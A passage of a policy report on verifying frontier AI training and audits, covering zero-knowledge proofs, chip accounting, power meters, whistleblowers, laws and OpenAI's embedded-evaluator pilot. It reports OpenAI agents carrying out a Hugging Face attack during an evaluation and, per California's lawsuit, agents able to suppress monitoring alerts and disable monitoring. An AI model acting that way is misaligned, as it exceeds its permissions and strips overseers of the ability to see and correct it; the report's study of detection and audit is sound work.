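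Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of this kind in August, called "double-blind evaluations". Previously, when outsiders evaluated a closed model, either they usually showed the developer their test prompts or the developer handed over the weights. The pilot hid the weights of Google's Gemini model from the evaluator and the prompts from Google. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes an earlier pilot by the privacy organisation OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic.

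Google's pilot used Google's own cloud service. That may satisfy an evaluator that mainly wants to keep its questions out of the next training run, but a rival government would have to believe that neither Google nor its government had tampered with the hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a handful of companies own the designs of these chips. They estimate that chips built for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. One proposal in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would put an extra processor beside each AI chip, in a tamper-proof case that would wipe its secrets if anyone broke in. Its designers recommend open-source components so that the public can audit how the processor checks claims.

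Attestation shows that a particular program ran, but *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* warns that it doesn't show that the program enforced the right rules about disclosure. A badly written checker could print confidential data in an error message and still produce a valid attestation.

A log of everything the enclave sends out would help catch this. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an AI service that has to declare what it discloses in a signed log. In one test, researchers captured the requests the service sent to an outside receiver and confirmed that the contents matched the declarations. The service also declared an investigation report before delivering it to the provider, and the user could retrieve the same text and the reasons for the disclosure. This is close to what Daley wants for an inspected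 party, but on the scale of a single service.

Running a check in an enclave need not slow it much. According to Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential AI services, Nvidia's H100 generation of chips computes at full speed in protected mode, and any delay comes from encrypting traffic between the AI chip and the ordinary processor beside it. Software can keep that traffic low when a model is only answering prompts, but examining the model's internal values creates much more of it, so that kind of check would take longer.

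### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, for example that the run behind a certain commitment used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer's software turns the calculation into a very long list of small equations and proves that the developer has numbers that satisfy them all. Random masking hides the numbers. A developer without a valid solution has a negligible chance of passing.

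The verifier doesn't need to trust the developer's computer, but the developer has to do far more computation. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) describes a system that proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 4 gigabytes of data. The proof took about 4,000 times as much computation as the training alone. At that rate, proving one hour of training would take five and a half months on the same machine.

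Proving every update of a frontier model would take far longer. Suppose a proof takes one second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and the time rises in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger, so each update would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A run with 937,500 updates would take one prover nearly 3,000 years. Many provers could share the work, but this estimate of the total work is probably too low because it ignores the millions of tokens that a frontier model processes in each update.

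Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way round this in June 2026, in which the developer proves small parts of the training that an auditor picks at random.

1. **Before training**, the developer commits to a private description of the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. The auditor picks random items from the dataset, and the developer proves that it has carried out one complete update on them as described.
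2. **During training**, the AI chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every update. Devices on the cables between machines separately hash the traffic.
3. **When the auditor issues a challenge**, it picks an update, a table of intermediate results and random entries in that table. It does this only after the developer can no longer change the hashes.
4. **To answer**, the developer reloads the stored weights and repeats the calculation. It then proves that the values match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic on the chosen entries is correct.

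Earlier proof systems replaced the chips' rounded arithmetic with an exact substitute and proved that the substitute was computed correctly. This system would check the rounded operations the chips performed. It would also keep the architecture secret, except for the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

The auditor checks 4,605 entries from a table that may have more than 100 million. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the auditor misses them all is at most about 0.99<sup>4605</sup>, or one in 10<sup>20</sup>. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, the check finds an error 37% of the time. The auditor also has to pick a falsified update to check, and the odds of doing so are the same as for replay. A developer that falsified one update out of 937,500 would probably go undetected after 300 random challenges.

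The developer can also commit to a limit before training. Each proof then carries a running total, such as

operations so far = operations before this update + operations in this update

together with a proof that the total is still under the limit. A claim about data would work differently, with the auditor sampling the dataset and a public program deciding whether each item is forbidden. A developer that has studied the program could perhaps reword its data until it passes.

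Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run the size of Llama 3. Most of this would pay for making the chips' results exactly repeatable. Storing the weights from the last 100 updates would take 81 terabytes, and the combined proof would take about 200 kilobytes. They estimate that verification itself would cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget. They cite an earlier estimate from Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Much of the saving comes from sampling, which gives less assurance than zero-knowledge proofs.

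These figures are projections for a system that nobody has built. The researchers think a deployable prototype is possible within about 36 months, but they list 13 open problems, including one that would force them to redesign the protocol if it can't be solved. They say nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward half of training, where the program calculates how to adjust the weights, for a model with at least a million parameters. They presumably mean a proof in the chips' own arithmetic, since they cite proofs for larger models in the substitute arithmetic. The estimated overhead could also rise, because one common way of dividing a model among chips currently loses 64 to 89% of its communication speed when its results have to be exactly repeatable.

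The design covers only the pre-training of dense models. It excludes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this is the simplest place to start, and that pre-training still uses more computation than any other stage of training and is the foundation for the later stages. It is a reasonable first target, but a developer could pass every check and then teach the model something forbidden in a later stage.

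The design also needs outside hardware, because a developer that made all the commitments itself could invent a consistent set for training that never took place. The devices on the cables prevent this only if the auditor can trust them, and they cannot monitor traffic between chips inside the same machine.

### Checks that need an outside judgement

A zero-knowledge proof can in principle cover ordinary calculations, such as counting operations or replaying an update. Some safety checks also need information from outside the computer, such as an expert's opinion or a laboratory test, which the verifier may need to decide whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen.

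Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that checks relying on an outside source, which they call an oracle, cannot in general be zero-knowledge. In one example, a company has designed a drug and wants to convince a partner that it works without revealing the molecule. The partner could order its own laboratory test, but it would need a sample, and analysing the sample would reveal the structure.

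The proof uses an enormous table of random zeros and ones. Each row has a secret label, which stands for a possible molecule, and each column stands for a test. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros. A cheating prover could pick any row, pretend it is all zeros, and otherwise send the same messages as an honest one. The verifier can catch this only by looking up a real entry in that row, which requires knowing the label. Because an honest prover's messages look the same, a verifier that can catch a cheat will also learn an honest prover's secret.

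The result holds even if both sides may calculate for much longer than the original check took. It also rules out a weaker form of privacy, in which the verifier may learn part but not all of the secret. No method can protect every check that uses an outside judgement, though some of these checks may still be possible without a leak.

Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem, in which the expert or laboratory uses a secret digital key to sign each answer together with its question. The developer can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed answers that support its claim. In a weapons evaluation, a panel of graders could sign its decisions, and the verifier would learn the overall result without reading the model's answers. But the graders would have to see the dangerous material, and the verifier would have to trust them to judge it honestly and keep the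 key safe.

### A true proof about an incomplete record

A proof about a committed record doesn't cover records that the developer never committed. A developer that hides a second, larger run can still validly prove that the committed one obeyed the limit. The running total doesn't reveal the hidden run, because it adds up only the updates in its own chain. A check in a trusted cluster or an enclave would give the same result, since it would also cover only what the developer brought in.

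Protecting secrets can make an omission harder to notice. An auditor who reads a raw log may come across an unfamiliar dataset name or a checkpoint that belongs to no declared run, but cannot notice either if the check returns only "pass". Daley expects restricted information like this to create doubt, which stronger cryptography does not remove.

The verifier can recover some of this evidence by asking for proof that the declared work accounts for all the time on a known set of chips, rather than just proof that one run obeyed the rules. The tamper-proof processors in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would support such claims, including claims that certain operations did not take place, but only for the chips they were attached to.

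## What would reveal a training run left out of the records?

No check of submitted records, whether a proof, a hash or a replay, can rule out a run that the developer kept secret. The verifier has to look for evidence of such a run outside those records.

Until 1991, the IAEA's routine nuclear inspections concentrated on material and sites that states had declared. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly at a research centre the agency visited regularly. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself.

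They divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. The verifier has to account for everything known clusters did and look for clusters it doesn't know about. Small violations on known and unknown clusters could add up to a large one, so they suggest setting the limit for each task at half the overall limit.

### Accounting for a whole fleet of chips

For known clusters, the verifier can extend the accounting used to check a single run's log. It lists every chip the developer owns or rents and calculates the most computation those chips could have done in a given period. It then subtracts the capacity the developer accounts for, including capacity used to serve customers or left idle, and asks the developer about the remainder.

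Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips, which provide 438 million chip-hours over a year. The developer declares that it spent 250 million on serving customers, 25 million on the 65-day training run from the earlier examples, 90 million on smaller runs and experiments, and 45 million on repairs and idle time. That leaves 28 million chip-hours unaccounted for, which is 6% of the total and enough to train the example model a second time.

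A small remainder is therefore informative only if the declared figures are accurate to within a few per cent. Larger fleets require more accurate figures. If the developer had ten times as many chips and used them in the same proportions, a 1% error in the figure for serving customers would be as large as the whole training run.

Some declarations will look odd even before anyone checks the figures. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. Such a claim wouldn't prove that the company had hidden a training run, but a verifier would reasonably ask to see the forecasts.

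### Figures from outside the developer

If the developer supplies the list of chips, it can leave some out. A verifier can compare the list with the records of chip makers and sellers. If a developer has bought 60,000 chips and lists 50,000, it has to explain where the other 10,000 are. Baker and colleagues also propose tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with inspectors checking the location and owner of a random sample.

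Sales records show who bought the chips but not what the chips computed. They are also least useful for chips already in circulation, because nobody tracked these from the start. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

Many developers rent their computing, so the cloud provider has its own figures for how they used it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud providers keep records for regulators and check what their customers report, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. They expect billing data and basic technical data to show how much computation a customer used and whether the customer was probably training a large model or running a finished one. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider can't tell what data the customer trained the model on or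 whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

A provider's records are most valuable when the provider is independent of the developer. Some AI companies own their data centres, and others have exclusive partnerships with the owners. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply in these cases, but the bills a company's own data centre issues are much weaker evidence than an independent provider's. They warn that developers could move their work to countries with less oversight, so the scheme would need many governments to take part.

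Records from the chips could link a machine to a particular run. In 2023, Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. An inspector would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to explain each one with a training transcript. A snapshot that fits no declared run would be direct evidence of a missing record.

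A modest random sample of chips could be enough to reveal a hidden run. If the run used 2% of the chips and each of those saved a snapshot during it, a sample of 150 would include at least one of the chips used in the run about 95% of the time. The inspector wouldn't need to know in advance which building or week to look at.

But the chips have to take accurate snapshots even though their owner may not want them to. Baker and colleagues suggest using secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. They outline a version in which the chip signs a certificate for each piece of work, and the owner can neither delete a certificate nor stop the chip from making one. They also doubt that present chips are secure enough. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies in 2024. Replacing 4 million insecure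 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### How much could a power meter rule out?

Chips need electricity to compute, and a meter on the supply cable doesn't depend on any software the developer controls, so power is an attractive check on total computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation a developer could still hide with such a meter in place.

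The energy used by an arithmetic operation isn't fixed. Even when the number format was known, the measured energy varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The same meter reading could therefore come from a given number of operations or from nearly twice as many.

They express the uncertainty as a fraction called β:

β = most hidden computation consistent with the power reading ÷ most the machine could compute in the same time

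The denominator assumes that the machine uses the number format the developer declared. Hidden work is limited by the uncertainty about energy use and by the machine time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work really takes up all the machine's time, β is zero regardless of the meter reading.

Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity (β = 1.16). β can exceed 1 because chips run some number formats faster than others. This figure is an upper bound that assumes several uncertain quantities all take the values most helpful to a cheat, which may not be possible at the same time. But in a test on real hardware, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity without making the energy total look suspicious.

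These results assume that the power readings are genuine and exact, and that the declared work took place. Both assumptions favour the verifier. A meter can't confirm the second, so the verifier would need replay or a similar check. The figure of 1.16 also assumes that the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work.

More information brings the bound down a long way. Each row of this table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

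| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work needs, from re-running it under the same operating conditions | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work resembles one of two language-model components that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chips were loaded and working throughout, so their background power use was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

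The bound in the second row requires the verifier to know the clock speed at which the developer's chips ran, and no deployable method can yet establish this if the owner doesn't cooperate. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. The third row depends on a guess about what the developer is hiding, and Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful work would use as much energy as their two examples.

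The study measured only Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and took energy readings from the chip's own counter. A meter on the supply cable would also include the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which would add uncertainty. The study gives the bound only for single chips, not for a whole data centre.

Even the lowest bound would allow a lot of undeclared computation in a large fleet. If that bound, 0.059, applied to the 50,000 chips in the earlier example, and each could do at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the meters would leave about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year unexplained, enough for two and a half runs of the example model. A verifier therefore shouldn't rely on power meters to rule out such a run. Power readings may still help identify the kind of work a cluster is doing, though the study didn't examine this. An unexpectedly large electricity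 supply may also help locate an undeclared cluster.

### People who know about the run

Large training runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by the developer for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice a large run, such as data centre maintenance staff.

A formal whistleblower programme could help these people report a missing run. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations, since an engineer who works on a second run may otherwise assume that the verifier knows about it. Employees would also meet the verifier regularly in person, so that nobody would draw attention by asking for a meeting. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could encourage them to speak.

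A hidden run is generally much more likely to be reported when more people are involved. If each of 300 staff had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95%. With 30 staff, it would be 26%. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because people in a carefully chosen team may share the same loyalties or fears. Automation could also reduce the number of engineers a run needs, though somebody would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

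Interviews may reveal a run even if nobody intends to report it, because people who have agreed on a false story have to keep their accounts consistent. Intelligence agencies can also look for evidence without the other side's permission, which makes them especially useful for finding unknown sites. But other countries may be unable to check an agency's findings, and an agency that publishes its evidence may lose the source that supplied it.

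### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. If fully built, each layer would check the declared work, account for known clusters and help find unknown ones. The table gives their view of how ready each layer was in 2025.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips keep trustworthy records of their own work | Some versions exist, but their security is doubtful |
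| Network taps | Record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Compare power use and other physical measurements with the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved, and trusted clusters have to be built |
| Whistleblower programmes | Help staff report violations privately | Ready to implement, but effectiveness is unclear |
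| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Simple and well precedented, but effectiveness is unclear |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence with or without cooperation | Well precedented, but effectiveness is unclear |

The paper is a working draft based on published research and 18 expert interviews. It gives no dates for when the three technical layers could withstand a determined state. The later power study, which Baker also co-wrote, supports that caution about the third layer.

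Several layers of detection help only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden run would together expose it 88% of the time. If all three relied on the same list of chips, one missing entry could defeat all of them. The layers that depend on people are useful partly because they can reinforce the technical ones. Anyone who wants to tamper with thousands of devices will probably need help from staff.

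### A system for the near term

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is more specific about what to build first, and proposes relying mainly on the network taps described earlier. To check that the records are complete, the verifier would test whether the declared work accounts for the traffic leaving a group of servers. If it doesn't, the servers may have been doing undeclared work.

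Cankaya expects that totals, such as the number of training operations or the share of chips used for training, won't be enough to stop a state from developing AI in secret. He wants evidence detailed enough to identify each calculation by a model. The verifier could also require proof of what is in the servers' memory, or fill it with random data, as in the deletion test described earlier. He estimates that filling the working memory of one group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling the drives would take hours.

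The system may need a monitored perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster links inside it, to cover a training run. Cankaya describes comparing the servers' capacity with their output as a supporting check, but leaves discussion of existing work on it to a later version.

He assumes physical monitoring of the cabling, the outside perimeter and everyone who enters the data centre. The system should take weeks or months to install and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. These are his design requirements, not forecasts, and some of the components don't exist yet.

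The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, is also studying simpler signals. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its researchers' workshop papers describes a program that uses memory use, power draw and similar measurements to tell whether a chip is training a model. A verifier could use it to find chips that appear to be training a model when their owner claims they are doing something else. But according to Kimpson and colleagues, such programs become less accurate when the owner disguises the work, and the measurements usually come from hardware that the owner controls.

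### Comparing sources in the way nuclear inspectors do

The IAEA doesn't expect one method to prove that a state's declaration is complete, so it compares three kinds of information: what the state reports, what the agency collects itself, and information from elsewhere, such as news reports and other states. It uses them to reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

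For AI, she suggests combining open sources, voluntary disclosures by developers, and outside checks such as inspections or monitoring of computing. Suppose a company declares 50,000 chips, shipping records suggest it received 60,000, and a news report mentions a data centre missing from its declaration. Each discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, but together they justify the first step of an agreed escalation, and the verifier knows what to ask about.

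Krawec studied 24 of the IAEA's tools and discusses three in detail. She rates a public database of open-source information as highly feasible because researchers could build it without permission from governments or developers. The IAEA's database collects new material twice a day and tags it by country and facility, and analysts then correct the tags. A version for AI could collect company announcements, patents, research papers and shipping information about computing hardware.

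She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating because it depends on developers' willingness. It is unlikely to expose a developer that is hiding something, although each statement gives a verifier another claim to compare with the evidence. Compulsory hardware inventories get a low rating because no central body can demand them. This is a serious obstacle for the accounting method, which starts with such an inventory. The open-source database could provide leads much sooner, but it can't supply a reliable total to subtract from.

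### Training spread over many sites

Most of these methods work best when a training run takes place in one large, conspicuous cluster. But developers can also split training across smaller sites connected over the internet. Rahman, a MIRI researcher, used published experiments to simulate how well this would work if every site were too small to trigger monitoring. According to MIRI, the simulated training could exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the highest threshold in current regulation, with less than $4 billion of hardware.

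The cost would deter many developers, but not one with a strong enough motive. Rahman proposes adding chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that chip tracking and whistleblower protections could still work when each site is fairly small, but that satellite images and inspections would be much less effective.

The seller would also have records of such a large chip purchase. Even if half of the $4 billion went on other equipment, the rest would buy about 65,000 chips at $30,000 each. Dividing them among many buildings wouldn't reduce that total. Baker and colleagues suggest that small owners could be exempt from tracking, but dividing the chips makes such exemptions riskier. Governments would have to either monitor more universities and small companies or accept a larger gap in tracking.

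### Dangerous models without a large run

Even a complete list of large training runs wouldn't include every dangerous model. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in five years, roughly what the formula gives for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Developers can also start from a model someone else has released, or build a small model for one narrow purpose.

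Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, but the verifier would have to find smaller runs within the same margins of error and would intrude on many more people. They could also restrict research into more efficient training, though checking what researchers are working on is a much broader task than measuring how much computation their chips do. Another of the papers in MIRI's summary examines more than 20 ways to verify such restrictions, including reviews of training code, and describes whistleblower protection as an easy place to start because it needs no new technology.

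Baker and colleagues think the purpose of verification is to keep watch on the most advanced models, so that governments understand new dangers and can prepare defences before many others can build equally capable models. They don't think verification can permanently stop a capability from spreading. If governments need more time, they could limit the manufacture and purchase of AI chips, which Baker and colleagues call costly.

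## What records do developers share today, and what does an on-site audit add?

No treaty yet requires developers to account for their chips or share their training transcripts. In late 2026, outsiders' access depends on a few laws, which mostly require reports, and on contracts that let the developer decide much of what outsiders may see.

### What the law can demand

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a staged scheme. It requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of the training process, the data and the computation. Under Article 91, the European Commission may ask for this documentation and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. In its request, the Commission must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

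If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the EU's AI Office evaluate the model. The office may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Neither article mentions entering a data centre or interviewing staff, so Europe's second stage allows a closer look at the model but falls short of an on-site audit.

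California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that this requirement did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The law's definition of an incident mainly covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation.

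California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack, calling the company's practices a public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI's lack of transparency has left the true extent of its violations unknown (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If the case goes ahead, pre-trial discovery could give the state internal records that SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to file.

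From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits, but only from 2028. Among bills introduced in California, SB 813 proposes state-approved private bodies to verify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 proposes a public register of AI auditors.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported in the autumn that no law yet required developers to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, pledging to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because the pledge is voluntary, developers can still negotiate what the auditor sees.

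### Outside evaluators inside the company

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes these embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, observing models during training, following decisions about the models and speaking directly to staff. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Many details were still unsettled in September, and Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

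OpenAI's terms are more specific. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table lists the main terms that OpenAI, the assessors and press reports have described.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, reinforcement learning results, intervention records and monitoring systems | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
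| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; test its monitoring | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves each of these in advance |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

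Apollo Research's access to OpenAI comes closest to the records a verifier would want. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, adds that the team will also get code and the available reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because the material is unfavourable.

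Outside readers can't easily check that last promise because they can't see why a record is missing. Apollo's best protection is its right to explain in public what it could not examine. It will publish two reports. Under the redaction terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo may say how the removal affects its conclusions. A register of withheld records, with a hash of each, would give firmer protection.

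Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. It quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve each member of the outside team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article bases its account of the restrictions largely on OpenAI's and Apollo's own announcements.

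OpenAI told the radio network that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners but judges that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Both points seem fair, because access to checkpoints, rewards and intervention records from a frontier training run is much more than a pre-release test usually involves, but an employee wouldn't normally need the company's permission to question a colleague.

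### The dismissed researchers

There had already been a dispute over the freedom to talk to colleagues and outsiders. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he says a manager told him orally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety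 organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property and says the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. In a joint letter, the three researchers said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

OpenAI gives a different account in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for that. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter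 said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR, but OpenAI included METR in the November pilot. The more lasting problem is that an engineer who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders may say as little as possible in interviews, whatever the true reason for the dismissals. Before interviews begin, an audit agreement should give staff written notice of what they may discuss and protect them from dismissal for discussing it.

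### What an auditor can do on site

An auditor with a login can search a developer's records herself instead of relying on the searches the developer chose to run. She could query the scheduler, the program that assigns work to the chips, for every job in the past year that used more than 1,000 chips, and compare the list with the declared training runs. She might find a hidden run on a declared cluster in an afternoon, whereas an outside verifier would have to estimate it from power readings and unaccounted-for chip-hours. According to Mother Jones, METR argued in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee studying the same question.

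The search is only as reliable as the scheduler's database, which a developer could also alter. But the developer would have to keep the false version consistent with billing, repair tickets, access logs and other systems that engineers use every day, which is much harder than falsifying a folder of extracts.

Interviews help an auditor learn which of those systems to search. "They tell you what you're missing," Von Arx says of employees. Under Apollo's terms, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone outside the approved list who approaches them. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

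This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But an employee may be discouraged from making a statement because the company will probably know what they said when it decides whether to confirm it. An auditor can reduce this problem by using interviews mainly to find leads. If an engineer mentions an abandoned test, the auditor can look for its transcripts and cite them in the report.

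An on-site auditor can also choose each test after seeing the result of the last one. Within the selected training run, METR is supposed to set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments as it goes. Outsiders who test a finished model usually don't have time for this. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

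Even with more time to test the finished model, outside evaluators would miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs, and outsiders can't test those procedures by prompting the model.

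Finally, an auditor can check that the logs record what happens. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Records from such a system might look complete and consistent to a verifier because the missing events were never logged.

The auditor can test whether the log misses events by causing some and checking whether they were recorded. She might start small training jobs, copy harmless files between machines or have an agent break a minor rule, all at times the logging team doesn't know. If the system misses 5% of such events, planting 60 gives about a 95% chance of exposing at least one gap. This test gives little evidence about whether the log would catch an agent that deliberately hides from it, so some of the planted events should involve a model trying to avoid detection. METR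 has run one stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on another assessment.

### Levels of assurance

Companies may call both a four-day test and a four-month investigation an audit, so readers need a way to tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose in January 2026.

AAL-1, the recommended starting point for frontier AI generally, represents the best of current practice and mostly supports conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the proposed near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are considered not yet feasible, but companies are encouraged to run early pilots of them.

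Some advocates of AI audits want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can pass every test while the organisation around it is unsafe. The audits would cover released products, internal use of models, information security and how managers make safety decisions. These advocates also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of confirming that the company met the ones it chose.

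OpenAI's pilot has some features of AAL-2, notably access to training records and information about internal use. But each assessor examines a narrow set of claims, and OpenAI selects much of the material and many of the people. The records review this report describes would also be hard to place on the AAL scale, because it could check a few claims about a training run more strictly than any current audit but would reveal nothing about how the company makes decisions.

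Assurance also differs from access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to pin down the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. They propose three levels:

- **AL1**: evaluators can send prompts and read the outputs, with minimal information about the model. This might suit a minor update.
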